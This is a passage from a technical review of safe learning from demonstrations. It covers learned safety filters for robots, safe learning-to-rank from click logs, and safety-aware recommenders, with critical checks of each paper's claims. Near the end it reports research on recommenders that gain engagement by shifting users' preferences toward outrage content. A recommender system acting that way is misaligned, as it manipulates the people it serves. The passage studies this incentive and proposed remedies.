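An earlier version by Yang, Chen and Gombolay, *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function* (2022), had no filter. It instead added a penalty to the training objective whenever the policy broke the barrier inequality. This cut the collision rate from 0.61 to 0.31 in a simulated drone task and from 1.00 to 0.80 on a racecar course with 16 moving obstacles. They attributed the remaining collisions to the balance between safety and reaching the goal, and suggested adding a filter as the next step.

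SECURE did much better. The table compares it with an unfiltered policy of the same kind, trained by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (training a policy until a classifier can't reliably distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's). Each cell gives the success rate, then the rate of dangerous events. In the driving task, a run can count towards both rates.

| Task | Without a filter | SECURE |
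|---|---|---|
| Drive among 16 moving cars (simulated) | 46.8% / 75.4% | 49.2% / 4.2% |
| Push a top-heavy block (simulated) | 52.9% / 31.3% | 96.6% / 0.0% |
| Cut tofu beside a person's arm (real robot) | 80% / 100% | 90% / 0% |

The cutting test had only ten runs per method, so at 95% confidence SECURE's true contact rate could still be as high as 26%.

Yang and colleagues also checked a learned barrier against a known one in a simple simulation with one obstacle. They trained it on 800 safe and 800 unsafe states and tested it on a grid of nine million. The learned barrier wrongly rejected 1.9% of the safe states and wrongly accepted 4.1% of the unsafe ones. A filter based on it can therefore let the robot enter a dangerous state even when every action passes the test. Yang and colleagues claim "empirical safety assurances", not absolute guarantees, and their evidence covers only the runs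 they measured.

### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

Yang and colleagues tested whether people without robotics training could use SECURE by asking 12 participants to teach a robot arm to serve coffee. Each participant guided the arm by hand through five deliveries. The robot then replayed the movements and paused at four points. At each pause, the participant moved their own arm around the robot and tilted the cup to show which positions and angles were safe. The session took less than an hour.

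In a second session, the participant fetched one of four books and turned to certain pages while the robot put the cup down nearby. The study compared four versions of the robot, in which the policy and the barrier were each learned from either the participant's own demonstrations or everyone's. The policy was trained by behavioural cloning. Each participant saw every version three times and filled in a ten-item questionnaire after each run.

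| Policy data | Barrier data | Task rating (of 105) | Safety (of 42) | Perceived safety (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| Own | Everyone's | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's | Own | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's | Everyone's | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

A shared policy with a personal barrier scored highest on all three measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The ranking makes sense, since people may agree on how to put down a cup but not on how close the robot can come. However, when the policy was also personal, the personal barrier scored lower than the shared one. Every version had a barrier, so the study can't show whether having one improved the ratings. Ten of the 12 participants were between 18 and 35, so the results may not apply to older people who need help at home.

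Participants' comments fit the idea that limits are personal. One participant described their own barrier as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". Another found the shared barrier too cautious because the robot avoided their arm whenever it was visible, even when it was far away.

### Learning from a wheelchair's collisions

SECURE requires the user to pick out near-dangerous states. In *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Prabhakar and Billard (2021) avoid this by having the user label only whole runs, as safe, as successful but too close to an obstacle, or as failed. Their method is for assistive wheelchairs, which are so hard to steer that new users will fail some runs.

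The difficulty is that most of a failed run is harmless. The method requires $h$ to be at or above a set level at every point of a successful run. At every point $x_j$ of a failed run, it asks for

$$h(x_j)\le r_f+\xi_j,\qquad \xi_j\ge0$$

where $r_f$ is a negative number and $\xi_j$ is an allowance for breaking the rule. The learner minimises the size of $h$ plus the sum of these allowances.

Suppose a user drives down a corridor twice, safely the first time and into a table the second. Points from the safe run must have $h\ge1$, and points from the failed run must have $h$ no greater than $r_f=-0.5$ plus an allowance. Where the runs overlap, $h$ must be at least 1, so the failed points need an allowance of 1.5. Only the failed run covers the last stretch before the table, so there the allowance can be zero and $h$ can be $-0.5$. This locates the cause of the failure without anyone marking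 it.

This gives successful runs priority over failed ones. If a user squeezes through a gap once and hits the door frame there nine times, any point the successful run shares with the failed ones must still count as safe, because the requirement set by the success is strict and those set by the nine failures can all be relaxed.

Prabhakar and Billard tested the method on a simulated point moving around one round obstacle. The learned function was negative inside the obstacle, even though the failed runs had stopped at its edge. They plan to let each user choose how large $h$ must be, so a cautious user could require a value above zero. They had not yet tried the method on a wheelchair, and they left formal guarantees to future work, so their results do not bound the chance of a collision in any state.

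### Changing the limits as trust grows

A safety limit that suits a new user may annoy them once they have more experience with the robot. Prabhakar and Billard (2022), in *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose letting users change the safety labels on old demonstrations. In their example, a robot tosses objects to a person, who at first labels slow throws as safe and fast ones as unsafe. After gaining experience, the person relabels the fast throws as safe, and the learner computes a new filter.

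Relabelling takes less time than recording new demonstrations. The robot could save more time by asking only about behaviour near the current limit, where the user is most likely to have changed their mind. It could also ask a new user only to rate runs that other people recorded. A wheelchair might need one filter per user, but a robot arm would need one per user for each task, because people may feel differently about the arm when it pours water than when it wipes a table.

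The paper is a proposal without experiments. Growing trust is a weak reason to relax a physical limit. If a robot makes 200 slow throws without hurting anyone, the chance of injury per slow throw could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. These throws also provide no direct evidence about fast throws, which the filter never allowed.

### Feeling safe and being safe

Prabhakar and Billard point out that most research on robots working with people deals with physical safety and neglects perceived safety. They argue that both affect whether people use a robot. A cautious user may reject a robot that seems reckless, while a more relaxed user may give up on one that is too slow.

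The coffee study has the opposite gap, because Yang and colleagues do not report how often the arm touched someone or spilled coffee. They cite the high ratings as evidence that the robot was safe, but both the "safety" and "perceived safety" scores come from the questionnaire. A person can feel comfortable when a cup is about to spill, or uneasy when the arm cannot reach them, so the ratings alone do not show whether the robot was physically safe.

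One participant felt that the robot was aiming the cup at their face. The camera system tracked only the wrist and elbow, and the robot's state representation included the person's arm but not their head, so neither barrier could have learned to keep the cup away from a face, no matter how many demonstrations were given. This is another example of the missing-feature problem.

### When the demonstrated limit is too loose

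A filter enforces the limit it has learned, even if that limit is too loose. If a confident user shows that 5 cm is an acceptable distance, the arm may come that close. If the filter checks five commands a second, a hand moving at 30 cm/s travels 6 cm between checks, so the user could touch the arm before the next one. Similarly, a user who demonstrates with a half-full cup might show that a tilt of 30 degrees is safe, and the robot could then spill a full cup.

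Learned limits can be too loose even when every label is correct. In the simulated driving task, Yang and colleagues cut near-dangerous examples to one for every four safe ones. The learned barrier then accepted every unsafe test state, and the collision rate rose from 3.3% to 73.7%, about the same as without a filter. The block-pushing task was less sensitive, but when one example in ten was near-dangerous, the block fell in 37% of runs. This imbalance is likely in practice because users will probably record far more ordinary behaviour than near misses.

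Wrong labels can do similar damage. When 10% of the labels were reversed in SECURE's block-pushing task, success fell from 99.3% to 77.6%, and the block toppled in 17% of runs instead of none. These results do not support Yang and colleagues' description of SECURE as robust even when half of the labels are wrong. In the driving task, the collision rate was only 5.3% with half the labels reversed. But reversing a random half of the labels removes all the information in them, so something other than an accurate barrier must explain the low rate.

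Prabhakar and Billard suggest combining the personal filter with one for the robot or the task. In the arm example, the combined barrier could be

$$h(s)=\min\big(h_{\text{fixed}}(s),\,h_{\text{user}}(s)\big)$$

With a fixed minimum of 20 cm, a user who asks for 50 cm gets 50 cm, and one who asks for 5 cm gets 20 cm. Users can make the robot more cautious but can't remove the protection the designer considers necessary. Changes in trust would affect only the part of the limit that the user sets.

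Two limits can also conflict. For example, an arm might be unable to back away from a hand quickly without tilting the cup too far. The filter then has no command that satisfies both limits, so the designer has to decide in advance which one matters more, or when the robot should stop and return control to a person.

### Pulling the policy towards safe actions

A filter has to run for as long as the robot does. If the policy often outputs unsafe actions, the filter often intervenes, and the robot's behaviour may differ greatly from what the policy learned. Cao and Borrelli therefore use the filter during training, so that the policy can run without it afterwards.

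The method alternates between imitation and safety updates. One imitation step moves the policy's actions towards the expert's, then several safety steps move each action towards its projection, the closest action the filter would accept. The expert's actions don't have to be safe.

The usual alternative is to add a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss. Suppose the expert moves an arm at 60 cm/s in a state where the limit is 40 cm/s. Minimising $(v-60)^2+\lambda(v-40)^2$ gives

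$$v=\frac{60+40\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The resulting speed is 50 cm/s for $\lambda=1$, 41.8 cm/s for $\lambda=10$ and 40.2 cm/s for $\lambda=100$. It is always above the limit, and very large penalties make training slow or unstable.

Suppose training alternates between imitation and safety steps, and the arm's speed starts at the limit of 40 cm/s. An imitation step moves it halfway to the expert's 60 cm/s, to 50 cm/s. If each safety step halves the excess over the limit, three steps bring the speed down to 41.25 cm/s and seven bring it to 40.08 cm/s. The number of safety steps per round grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the excess approaches zero.

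A neural network complicates this because its weights are shared, so correcting the action in one state also changes the actions in others. The theorem assumes that the resulting error is at most a fraction $\kappa_S<1$ of each intended correction. If the method recomputes the projections before every safety step, the policy's actions then approach the safe set in every training state. If imitation steps have a similar error $\kappa$, and $\kappa+\kappa_S<1$, the final distance from the best safe imitation is at most

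$$\frac{\kappa+\kappa_S}{1-\kappa-\kappa_S}\,d_\star$$

where $d_\star$ is the distance between the expert's actions and the nearest safe ones. For $\kappa=0.1$ and $\kappa_S=0.4$, the bound equals $d_\star$.

The theorem covers only the states in the training data, so a policy could still act unsafely in a state between two of them. In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) try to cover nearby states as well by training a simulated drone on worst-case variations around the expert's path and adding a safety term.

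### Fewer violations on the racetrack

Cao and Borrelli tested their method on the simulated racing car, using DAgger to collect the data. They ran the trained policies without a filter and counted an episode as a violation if the car left the track or turned more than 90 degrees from the track's direction.

| Training | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 |
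| Imitating the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 |
| Penalty, at its best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 |
| Alternating steps | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 |

The second row shows that safe examples alone were not enough. The filtered expert never broke the limits, but policies that imitated it did.

Alternating steps worked this well only when the safety steps were large enough. With smaller ones, 12.7% of episodes still had a violation. All seven violations in the table came from two of the six training runs, so the risk depends partly on which trained policy a team deploys.

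The theorem doesn't explain the improvement, because its conditions did not hold. The filter changed the action in only 6% to 7.5% of the states used for safety steps, yet 88% to 95% of the resulting squared change in the policy's output fell on states that needed no correction. $\kappa_S$ was therefore about 0.94 or more, which is too high for the second bound. The theorem also requires a convex safe set, but the filter's was not convex, and the filter only approximated its projections by comparing 57 candidate actions.

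Cao and Borrelli found that the benefit came from the data. The safety steps changed how the car drove while DAgger was collecting states, and the expert's actions in those states made better examples. When they trained new policies by plain imitation on the data from runs with safety steps, 13 of 360 episodes had violations, compared with 110 when they used data from ordinary runs.

The method came closer to the theory in a simpler control problem, where about 70% of the training states needed a correction. Between 0% and 1% of runs left the permitted range, compared with 58% for a policy trained without safety steps. This result and the 1% on the racetrack were measured in particular simulated runs, so they aren't bounds for new tracks or conditions. Cao and Borrelli still recommend keeping a filter as a fallback.

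### A region where a camera-based policy works

Both the filters and the safety steps need someone to specify which actions are safe. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) instead ask where a policy can reliably do its task. They define a policy as having an execution guarantee from a region if it achieves its highest attainable success rate whenever it starts there, so a policy that succeeds at most 70% of the time can still have one.

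They build the region for robot arms with a camera near the gripper:

1. They take the arm's positions from the demonstrations and generate many variations by shifting and rotating them.
2. They score how visible the goal would be from each position. The score is highest when the goal is in the centre of the image and zero when it is out of view.
3. They build a 3D model of the scene from the demonstration images and use it to render what the camera would see from each position. The policy's own image encoder turns this picture into 512 numbers.
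4. They measure how far these numbers are from those of the demonstration images. The greater the distance $D$, the lower the familiarity score, $e^{-D^2/2}$.
5. They multiply the two scores to get $h$, and discard positions that are too close to the table, too far from the goal or at an unusual angle.

When the arm nears the edge of the region, a recovery controller replaces the policy's command with the closest one that keeps the arm inside. The proof uses Nagumo's 1942 result that a system stays in a region if its velocity at the boundary never points outwards. The controller's constraint, as printed, limits how fast the arm can move further into the region, which is presumably a misprint.

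The boundary is also unclear. The paper places it at $h=0$, but $h$ is the product of two nonnegative scores, so it can't fall below zero, and the paper gives no other cut-off. In the familiarity formula, the average of $D^2$ over the images that define the reference distribution always equals the number of dimensions, here 512. A demonstration image at this average distance would score $e^{-256}$, or about $10^{-111}$, so the actual program must rescale the score in some way.

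In principle, the guarantee covers every state in the region, not just the demonstrated ones. But Nagumo's result shows only that the arm can stay inside the region. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the policy will then succeed, on the basis that it works wherever it can see and recognise the goal. A robot can see a cup and still fail to grasp it, and they acknowledge that their method does not model whether a grasp will work. They also assume that nothing hides the goal unless the demonstrations included the same obstruction.

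Researchers tested two policies, with and without a recovery controller, on a real robot that sorted sweets into a bin, using 20 to 50 runs per setting. In undisturbed runs, the policies alone succeeded at most 62% and 70% of the time, and adding the controller raised these highest rates to 87% and 85%. When the researchers started the arm in new positions, pushed it during the task and added distracting objects, the success rates were 42% and 45% without the controller and 84% and 83% with it.

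These large improvements don't quite fit the definition. The recovery controller raised success well above the "best" rate that the researchers had measured for each policy, so that rate was not the highest attainable. Ahmed and colleagues also make the stronger claim that any run that stays in the region reaches the goal. But about 15% of the real runs with recovery failed, so either the arm sometimes left the region or staying inside it was not enough to reach the goal.

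The tests measured only whether the robot finished the task. If the robot dropped a sweet on the table or hit somebody's hand, either run would count as a failure, and if it brushed the hand but still got the sweet to the bin, the run would count as a success.

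## Recommender systems that stay close to trusted behaviour

Most search engines and film services already have a ranking system, or ranker, that their users accept. Its logs record each request, the items the ranker showed, their order and which ones the user clicked. These logs serve as demonstrations, with the old ranker as the demonstrator and each list it showed as an action. Because the clicks give a rough idea of how well each list worked, a new ranker can try to beat the old one. Safety means that the new ranker doesn't do much worse than the old one while it learns.

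### Why a click is weak evidence

If a user clicks on a film, they saw its title and it interested them. If they don't click, they may dislike the film or may never have looked that far down the list. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, use a standard model that separates the two:

$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{examined}\mid\text{rank})\times P(\text{relevant})$$

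In the simulations, the user examines the item at rank $k$ with probability $1/k^2$, which is 100% at the top and 4% at rank 5. This creates position bias, meaning that clicks depend on an item's rank as well as on the user's interest. A film that interests every user is clicked only 4% of the times it is shown at rank 5, while a film that interests one user in ten is clicked 10% of the times it is shown at the top.

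Users also click on top results because they trust the ranker. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) models this trust bias by adding a chance that users click on an irrelevant item, and this chance is highest at the top rank. With values taken from earlier observations, the model gives an irrelevant item at rank 1 a 65% chance of being clicked, compared with only 60% for a perfectly relevant item at rank 5.

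### Giving more weight to clicks far down the list

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects for position bias by dividing each click by the probability that the user examined the item. Suppose the old ranker always shows film A at rank 1 and film B at rank 5.

| Film | Chance of examination | Clicks in 1,000 displays | Weight of each click | Estimated interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 300 | 1 | 30% |
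| B | 4% | 20 | 25 | 50% |

The raw clicks favour A, but IPS correctly finds that B interests more people. To estimate the clicks per list that a new ranker $\pi$ would get, the method uses

$$\hat U(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_d\frac{\rho(d)}{\rho_0(d)}\,c_i(d)$$

Here $c_i(d)$ is 1 if the user clicked item $d$ in interaction $i$, and $\rho_0(d)$ and $\rho(d)$ are the chances that a user examines $d$ under the old and new rankers. If the new ranker swaps A and B, the estimated clicks from the two films rise from 0.32 to 0.51 per list.

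The estimate is correct on average but can be far off when an item has rarely been shown. With 100 displays instead of 1,000, film B gets at most one click 40% of the time, and its estimated interest is then 25% or less. Overestimates are more dangerous, because a learner that picks the highest estimates would promote those films. A film at rank 5 that interests only 10% of users has a 6% chance of getting two or more clicks in 100 displays, which makes it look at least as good as B. Among 1,000 such films, about 60 would look this good by luck. If the old ranker never showed an item, there are no clicks to reweight, so weighting cannot correct its estimate.

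One common fix is to set a minimum for $\rho_0$. Gupta and colleagues use $10/\sqrt N$ during training, which is 0.1 for 10,000 interactions. A click at rank 5 then counts 10 times instead of 25, so extreme estimates are less common. But B's estimated interest falls to 20%, below A's, so the minimum brings back some of the position bias that IPS removes.

Cief, Kveton and Kompan, in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, instead rank items by a lower confidence bound on their appeal:

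$$\frac{\text{clicks}}{n}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times users examined the item. With $\delta=0.05$, an item with one click from one examination scores $-0.22$, while an item with 500 clicks from 1,000 examinations scores 0.46. They prove that the resulting list is close to the best possible one if users have often examined the items on that best list. This is helpful when the old ranker was already good. The proof relies on an assumed model of clicks, and it compares the new list with the best list, not with the old one.

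### Penalising distance from the trusted ranking

Gupta and colleagues' 2023 method subtracts a penalty from the IPS estimate, and the penalty grows as the new ranker's lists differ more from the old ranker's.

The method has to measure this distance in a useful way. There are about 4 million ways to fill five places from 23 documents, so two rankers may never produce the same list even when their lists are nearly identical. The method therefore compares how much attention each document gets. If $\rho'_0(d)$ and $\rho'(d)$ are document $d$'s shares of users' total attention under the old and new rankers, the distance for one query is

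$$d_2=\sum_d\frac{\rho'(d)^2}{\rho'_0(d)}$$

This equals 1 when the two rankers spread attention in the same way. With the examination probabilities above, swapping the items at ranks 4 and 5 raises it to 1.01, while swapping those at ranks 1 and 5 raises it to 17.4.

The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true number of clicks per list satisfies

$$U(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat U(\pi)-\sqrt{\frac ZN\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot d_2}$$

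$Z$ is the average number of items a user examines per list, here 1.46. The method trains the ranker to maximise the right-hand side. In the film example, swapping A and B raises the estimate by 0.19 clicks. With $\delta=0.05$ and 400 interactions, the swap also raises the penalty from 0.26 to 1.10, so the method keeps the old order. After about 7,600 interactions, the gain exceeds the extra penalty. Smaller moves become worthwhile earlier, so the method can promote B gradually.

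Gupta and colleagues tested this on Yahoo! Webscope, MSLR-WEB30k and Istella, three public collections of queries and documents. They trained the trusted ranker on 3% of the human relevance judgements and simulated the clicks. The table gives NDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the top five results match the human judgements.

| Collection | Trusted ranker | IPS, 400 interactions | Safe method, 400 interactions | IPS, 1 billion | Safe method, 1 billion |
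|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! | 0.677 | 0.659 | 0.677 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| MSLR-WEB30k | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 0.481 | 0.480 |
| Istella | 0.635 | 0.576 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.706 |

The safe method initially performed worse than the trusted ranker but matched it after roughly 125 to 400 interactions, while plain IPS needed about 1,100 to 11,000. Gupta and colleagues attribute the early shortfall to having to estimate the trusted ranker's behaviour from the logs, and suggest that it might disappear where that ranker is fully known.

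The theorem is weaker than their conclusion that, with high confidence, rankers trained this way never make the user experience worse. The penalty is 0.26 clicks even for the old ranker, so a new ranker with an equally good lower bound could be worse by that much. In the simulations, where each document was relevant to 20% to 30% of users, a list earned only 0.29 to 0.44 clicks in total. The good results at 400 interactions therefore go well beyond what the theorem guarantees.

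The proof also assumes the new ranker was chosen before anyone looked at the data. In practice, training searches through many rankers and keeps the one with the best lower bound. If each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the search tends to favour rankers whose bounds are too high. Testing the chosen ranker on separate logs would avoid this.

The proof also mistakenly leaves out how much the average number of clicks varies between queries. If users examine all five items, and half of all queries have five relevant documents while the other half have none, the variance per interaction is 6.25, but the theorem's upper bound is 5. The error has less effect with the examination probabilities used in the simulations, where correcting it raises the penalty for an unchanged fixed ranking from 0.26 to at most 0.31.

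### Limiting the change when clicks mislead

The 2023 guarantee depends on the click model being accurate. If competitors click on bad results to promote them, or if the logs are faulty, more data shrinks the penalty and makes the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

Gupta and colleagues first extended the penalty to trust bias and to a more accurate estimator, called doubly robust, which predicts each document's relevance and then corrects the predictions with weighted clicks. The extended method still relies on a click model. The main experiments also set $\delta=0.95$, at which the theorem guarantees only a 5% probability that the bound holds.

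Their other method, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), removes the reward for moving a document far from its old position. Suppose users click a perfectly relevant document 100%, 79%, 70%, 65% and 60% of the time at ranks 1 to 5. Moving it from rank 5 to rank 3 multiplies its chance of a click by 1.17, and moving it to rank 1 multiplies that chance by 1.67. If PRPO caps this ratio at 1.15, both moves earn the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by moving the document above rank 3. Similarly, a lower limit on the ratio removes the reward for pushing a document far down when the data suggest it is bad.

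The safety theorem requires no model of user behaviour. It states that, however small a change in performance is acceptable, the two limits can be set to keep the actual change within that amount. The proof sets both limits to 1, which is supposed to make the new ranking identical to the old one. The system would then be safe in this sense because it would never learn anything. The theorem doesn't bound the harm possible at settings that allow learning.

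The proof also does not cover ties. Suppose misleading clicks make the top document look bad and the second one look good. With both limits at 1, swapping the two documents leaves PRPO's objective unchanged, because the objective does not count moving the seemingly good document up or the seemingly bad one down. Both orders are therefore optimal, and the theorem holds only if the learner keeps the old order in a tie.

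When simulated users clicked as expected, the doubly robust method without a safety measure performed much worse than the trusted ranker with fewer than 100,000 interactions. PRPO and the extended penalty method matched the trusted ranker within about 500 queries. In further simulations, users clicked most on irrelevant documents. With fixed limits, PRPO's performance then fell by at most about 12% on Yahoo!, 10% on MSLR-WEB30k and 20% on Istella. The extended penalty method got much worse as data accumulated, even at its most cautious setting.

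PRPO did not combine this protection with unrestricted learning. In the ordinary experiments, the limits widened as data accumulated, from 0.1 and 10 at 1,000 interactions to 0.0001 and 10,000 at a million. The widest limits would give little protection against reversed clicks. Even limits of 0.5 and 2 allow any reordering of five documents that the old ranker always showed, because moving from rank 5 to rank 1 changes the ratio by only 1.67. These narrower limits mainly restrict documents that the old ranker seldom showed.

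### Testing a new ranker before deploying it

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) leaves training unrestricted but controls deployment. Its Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) trains a new ranker on the logs while the old one keeps serving users. After each interaction, SEA computes a confidence interval for each ranker's performance. It deploys the new ranker only when its lower bound is at least as high as the old ranker's upper bound.

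If the old ranker scores 0.60 and the new one 0.65, each with a margin of 0.03, SEA keeps the old ranker because the new one's lower bound (0.62) is below the old one's upper bound (0.63). Once both margins fall to 0.025, SEA deploys the new ranker. The logs then include lists that the old ranker would never have shown, so SEA can learn about items it couldn't learn about before.

The margins shrink slowly if the old system rarely took some actions. One part of SEA's margin is

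$$\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)}$$

where $t$ is the number of interactions and $b$ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest probability of any logged action. With a maximum reward of 1, a smallest probability of 1% and $\delta=0.05$, this part alone stays above 0.01 until about 86,000 interactions.

Under the theorem, SEA avoids deploying a worse ranker at any given time with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90% for $\delta=0.05$. This bound applies to a single check, so it doesn't limit the chance of a bad deployment over a whole run. SEA checks after every interaction, up to 10 million times in the ranking experiments. As in the 2023 method, SEA tests a ranker on the same data used to train it, which the proof does not account for.

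Jagerman and colleagues saw no bad deployments in their experiments on text classification and document ranking. The drawback of caution was clearest when simulated clicks were nearly random. On MSLR-WEB10K, SEA remained at a score of 0.32, while a method that learned online without a safety check reached 0.40. On Istella-s, however, SEA never changed the ranker and kept a score of 0.64, while the online method ended at 0.60.

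A version of SEA that compared the two estimates without confidence intervals also appeared safe in every experiment, and it usually improved sooner. With noise-free clicks on MSLR-WEB10K, its total gain over the old ranker after a million rounds was a third larger than SEA's. The intervals produced no measurable safety benefit in these experiments, though they may prevent failures too rare for experiments of this size to reveal.

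### Recommending treatments by imitation

All of these guarantees cover an average over users and queries, so a ranker that meets them can still harm a few users. The harm can be much worse when the system recommends medical treatments, where a doctor's past decisions are a better guide than clicks.

*Recommending safe actions by learning from sub-optimal demonstrations* (Boecking and Philipp, 2020) proposes a system that recommends rehabilitation activities. Doctors' choices are safe but may not be best for a particular patient, so the system should imitate doctors closely when the patient is near a dangerous state and have more freedom otherwise.

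Their method takes the most extreme state in the demonstrations as the safety limit. If the highest pulse during any demonstrated treatment was 150, for example, the limit is 150, and the method might treat every state with a pulse above 140 as critical. It then changes the mix of training examples. A "safety focus" of 50% means half of the examples come from critical states. The training is ordinary behavioural cloning, and the critical examples aren't labelled as critical for the learner.

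Boecking and Philipp did not have enough clinical data, so they tested the method on a car-racing game in which the distance to the edge of the track represented the patient's condition. They recorded 4,692 state-action pairs and observed each trained policy for two episodes.

| Safety focus | Average reward | Average safety score | Spread of safety score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 13.1 | 16.4 |
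| 10% | 229 | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 697 | 21.4 | 11.1 |
| 80% | 550 | 20.9 | 14.1 |

Extra practice near the edge of the track seems to have improved both safety and reward, but two episodes per setting are very little evidence. The average score also doesn't show how often the car left the track.

The study doesn't prove that the policy respects the limit. The mathematical description includes constraints, but training only changes how often the learner sees certain examples, so the finished policy could still recommend an unsafe treatment. One dangerous demonstration would also loosen the limit for every patient, much as one reckless driver expands CoCoRL's safe set. A single limit on pulse may be wrong for a patient with a heart condition, even if every demonstration was safe for the patient involved.

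### Respecting one user's sensitivities

Films can also be harmless to most people but distressing to a few. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies conversational recommenders built on large language models, which suggest films or games. In the paper's example, someone wants a film in which a woman fights monsters, for an eight-year-old girl with a phobia of firearms. *Resident Evil* has the right plot but is unsuitable for her, while *Coraline* meets the request and is suitable.

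To measure such failures, they built a benchmark from real requests on Reddit. A language model assigned each film request one of 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore. The researchers then added a sentence like "I'm squeamish, so nothing too graphic please" to the conversation. For each film, they calculated a risk score from the severity ratings in IMDb's parental guide. These run from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and each sensitivity gives them different weights. For gore, violence has weight 1 and frightening scenes 0.3. A film with severe violence and mildly frightening scenes scores

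$$\frac{1\times3+0.3\times1}{3\times(1+0.3)}\approx0.85$$

Scores of 0.66 or more count as unsafe. A second database, DoesTheDogDie, lists specific triggers such as the death of a pet, and any match raises the score to 1.

A language model first learns from recommendation lists with the unsafe items removed and from short explanations of each removal. In the second stage of training, it produces eight lists for each request. It earns rewards for naming items that Reddit users had recommended and for giving exactly ten suggestions, and loses reward for unsafe items, especially near the top of a list. Each type of reward is rescaled separately so that matches with the Reddit recommendations, which are rare, still affect training.

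The table shows the share of the top five suggestions that were unsafe, and the share of Reddit users' own recommendations that appeared in the top ten.

| Model | Unsafe films | Films found | Unsafe games | Games found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 11.3% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 13.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 21.8% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first stage | 2.2% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 24.7% |
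| Llama-3.1-8B, both stages | 1.2% | 11.1% | 1.9% | 29.1% |

The trained model suggested 96.5% fewer unsafe films than GPT-5.2, though it found somewhat fewer of the recommended films. Most of the safety improvement came from the first stage. The results for games are harder to compare because a model that names games outside the catalogue can appear safe.

Hao and colleagues give no proof, and their method does not strictly enforce the user's limits. A 1.2% rate means that up to 6% of users could see at least one unsafe film among the top five. Since the risk score is a lookup, a program could delete every item that exceeds the threshold before the user sees it. This would remove all violations detectable from the database, provided the program identified the user's sensitivity correctly. The study did not compare SafeCRS with such a filter.

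The database can also be wrong. For games, the score depends on the age rating, and a game rated "Teen" can never score above 0.6. Such a game therefore counts as safe for someone who avoids gore, even if its official description mentions blood and gore. When people checked 50 of the film examples, they judged that the recommendations kept as safe respected the stated preference in only 74% of cases. People also checked 150 sets of recommendations from two other trained models and judged about 0.4% of the suggestions unsafe. For the smaller of these models, the rate based on the database was 0.06%.

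Rare sensitivities have little effect on the overall figure. Sensitivity to self-harm and suicide accounts for 0.82% of the film data, or about 10 of the 1,212 test conversations if the test set has the same mix. Fear of needles accounts for 0.01%, so the test set probably has no conversations about it. The benchmark assigns only one sensitivity to each conversation, although the request for the eight-year-old mentions firearms, gore and jump scares.

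### When recommendations change what people want

Every method in this section treats the user's preferences as something to discover or respect, but recommendations can also change them. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* treats this feedback loop between recommendations and preferences as a safety problem and links well-known failures of recommender systems to flaws in how they handle it.

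In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) argue that a system trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to make its users easier to satisfy. Suppose the system shows a user one item per visit, and the user clicks on ordinary news 50% of the time and outraged commentary 30% of the time. After ten visits of seeing only commentary, the user develops a taste for it and clicks on it 80% of the time. Over 100 visits, showing only news earns about 50 clicks, while showing only commentary earns about $10\times0.3+90\times0.8=75$. A system that plans for all 100 visits would therefore choose commentary, while one that looks only one visit ahead would choose news.

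IPS can't detect when recommendations change a user's taste, because its click model assumes that a document's relevance doesn't depend on what the user saw before. A change in taste that led to more clicks would count as an improvement under a guarantee measured in clicks.

Staying close to a trusted ranker limits how much new influence an update can have, but small changes can accumulate. If each new ranker becomes the trusted one for the next update, and each can raise a document's exposure by 15%, ten updates can roughly quadruple it. Comparing every update with the original ranker would prevent this drift, although the original may have been changing people's tastes for years.

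Carroll and colleagues propose training a model on past interactions to predict, before a new recommender is deployed, how it would change users' preferences. They then penalise recommenders that push preferences outside a range considered safe, such as the preferences users would have developed without the recommender's influence. In simulations, this avoided manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement.

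The remedy depends on predicting how people's preferences would change, with no guarantee that the prediction is right. The past interactions come from people who were already using a recommender, so they offer little direct evidence of how preferences develop without one. Someone must also decide which changes are acceptable. A rule that penalises every change would count it as harm if a music service changed a listener's preferences by introducing them to jazz.
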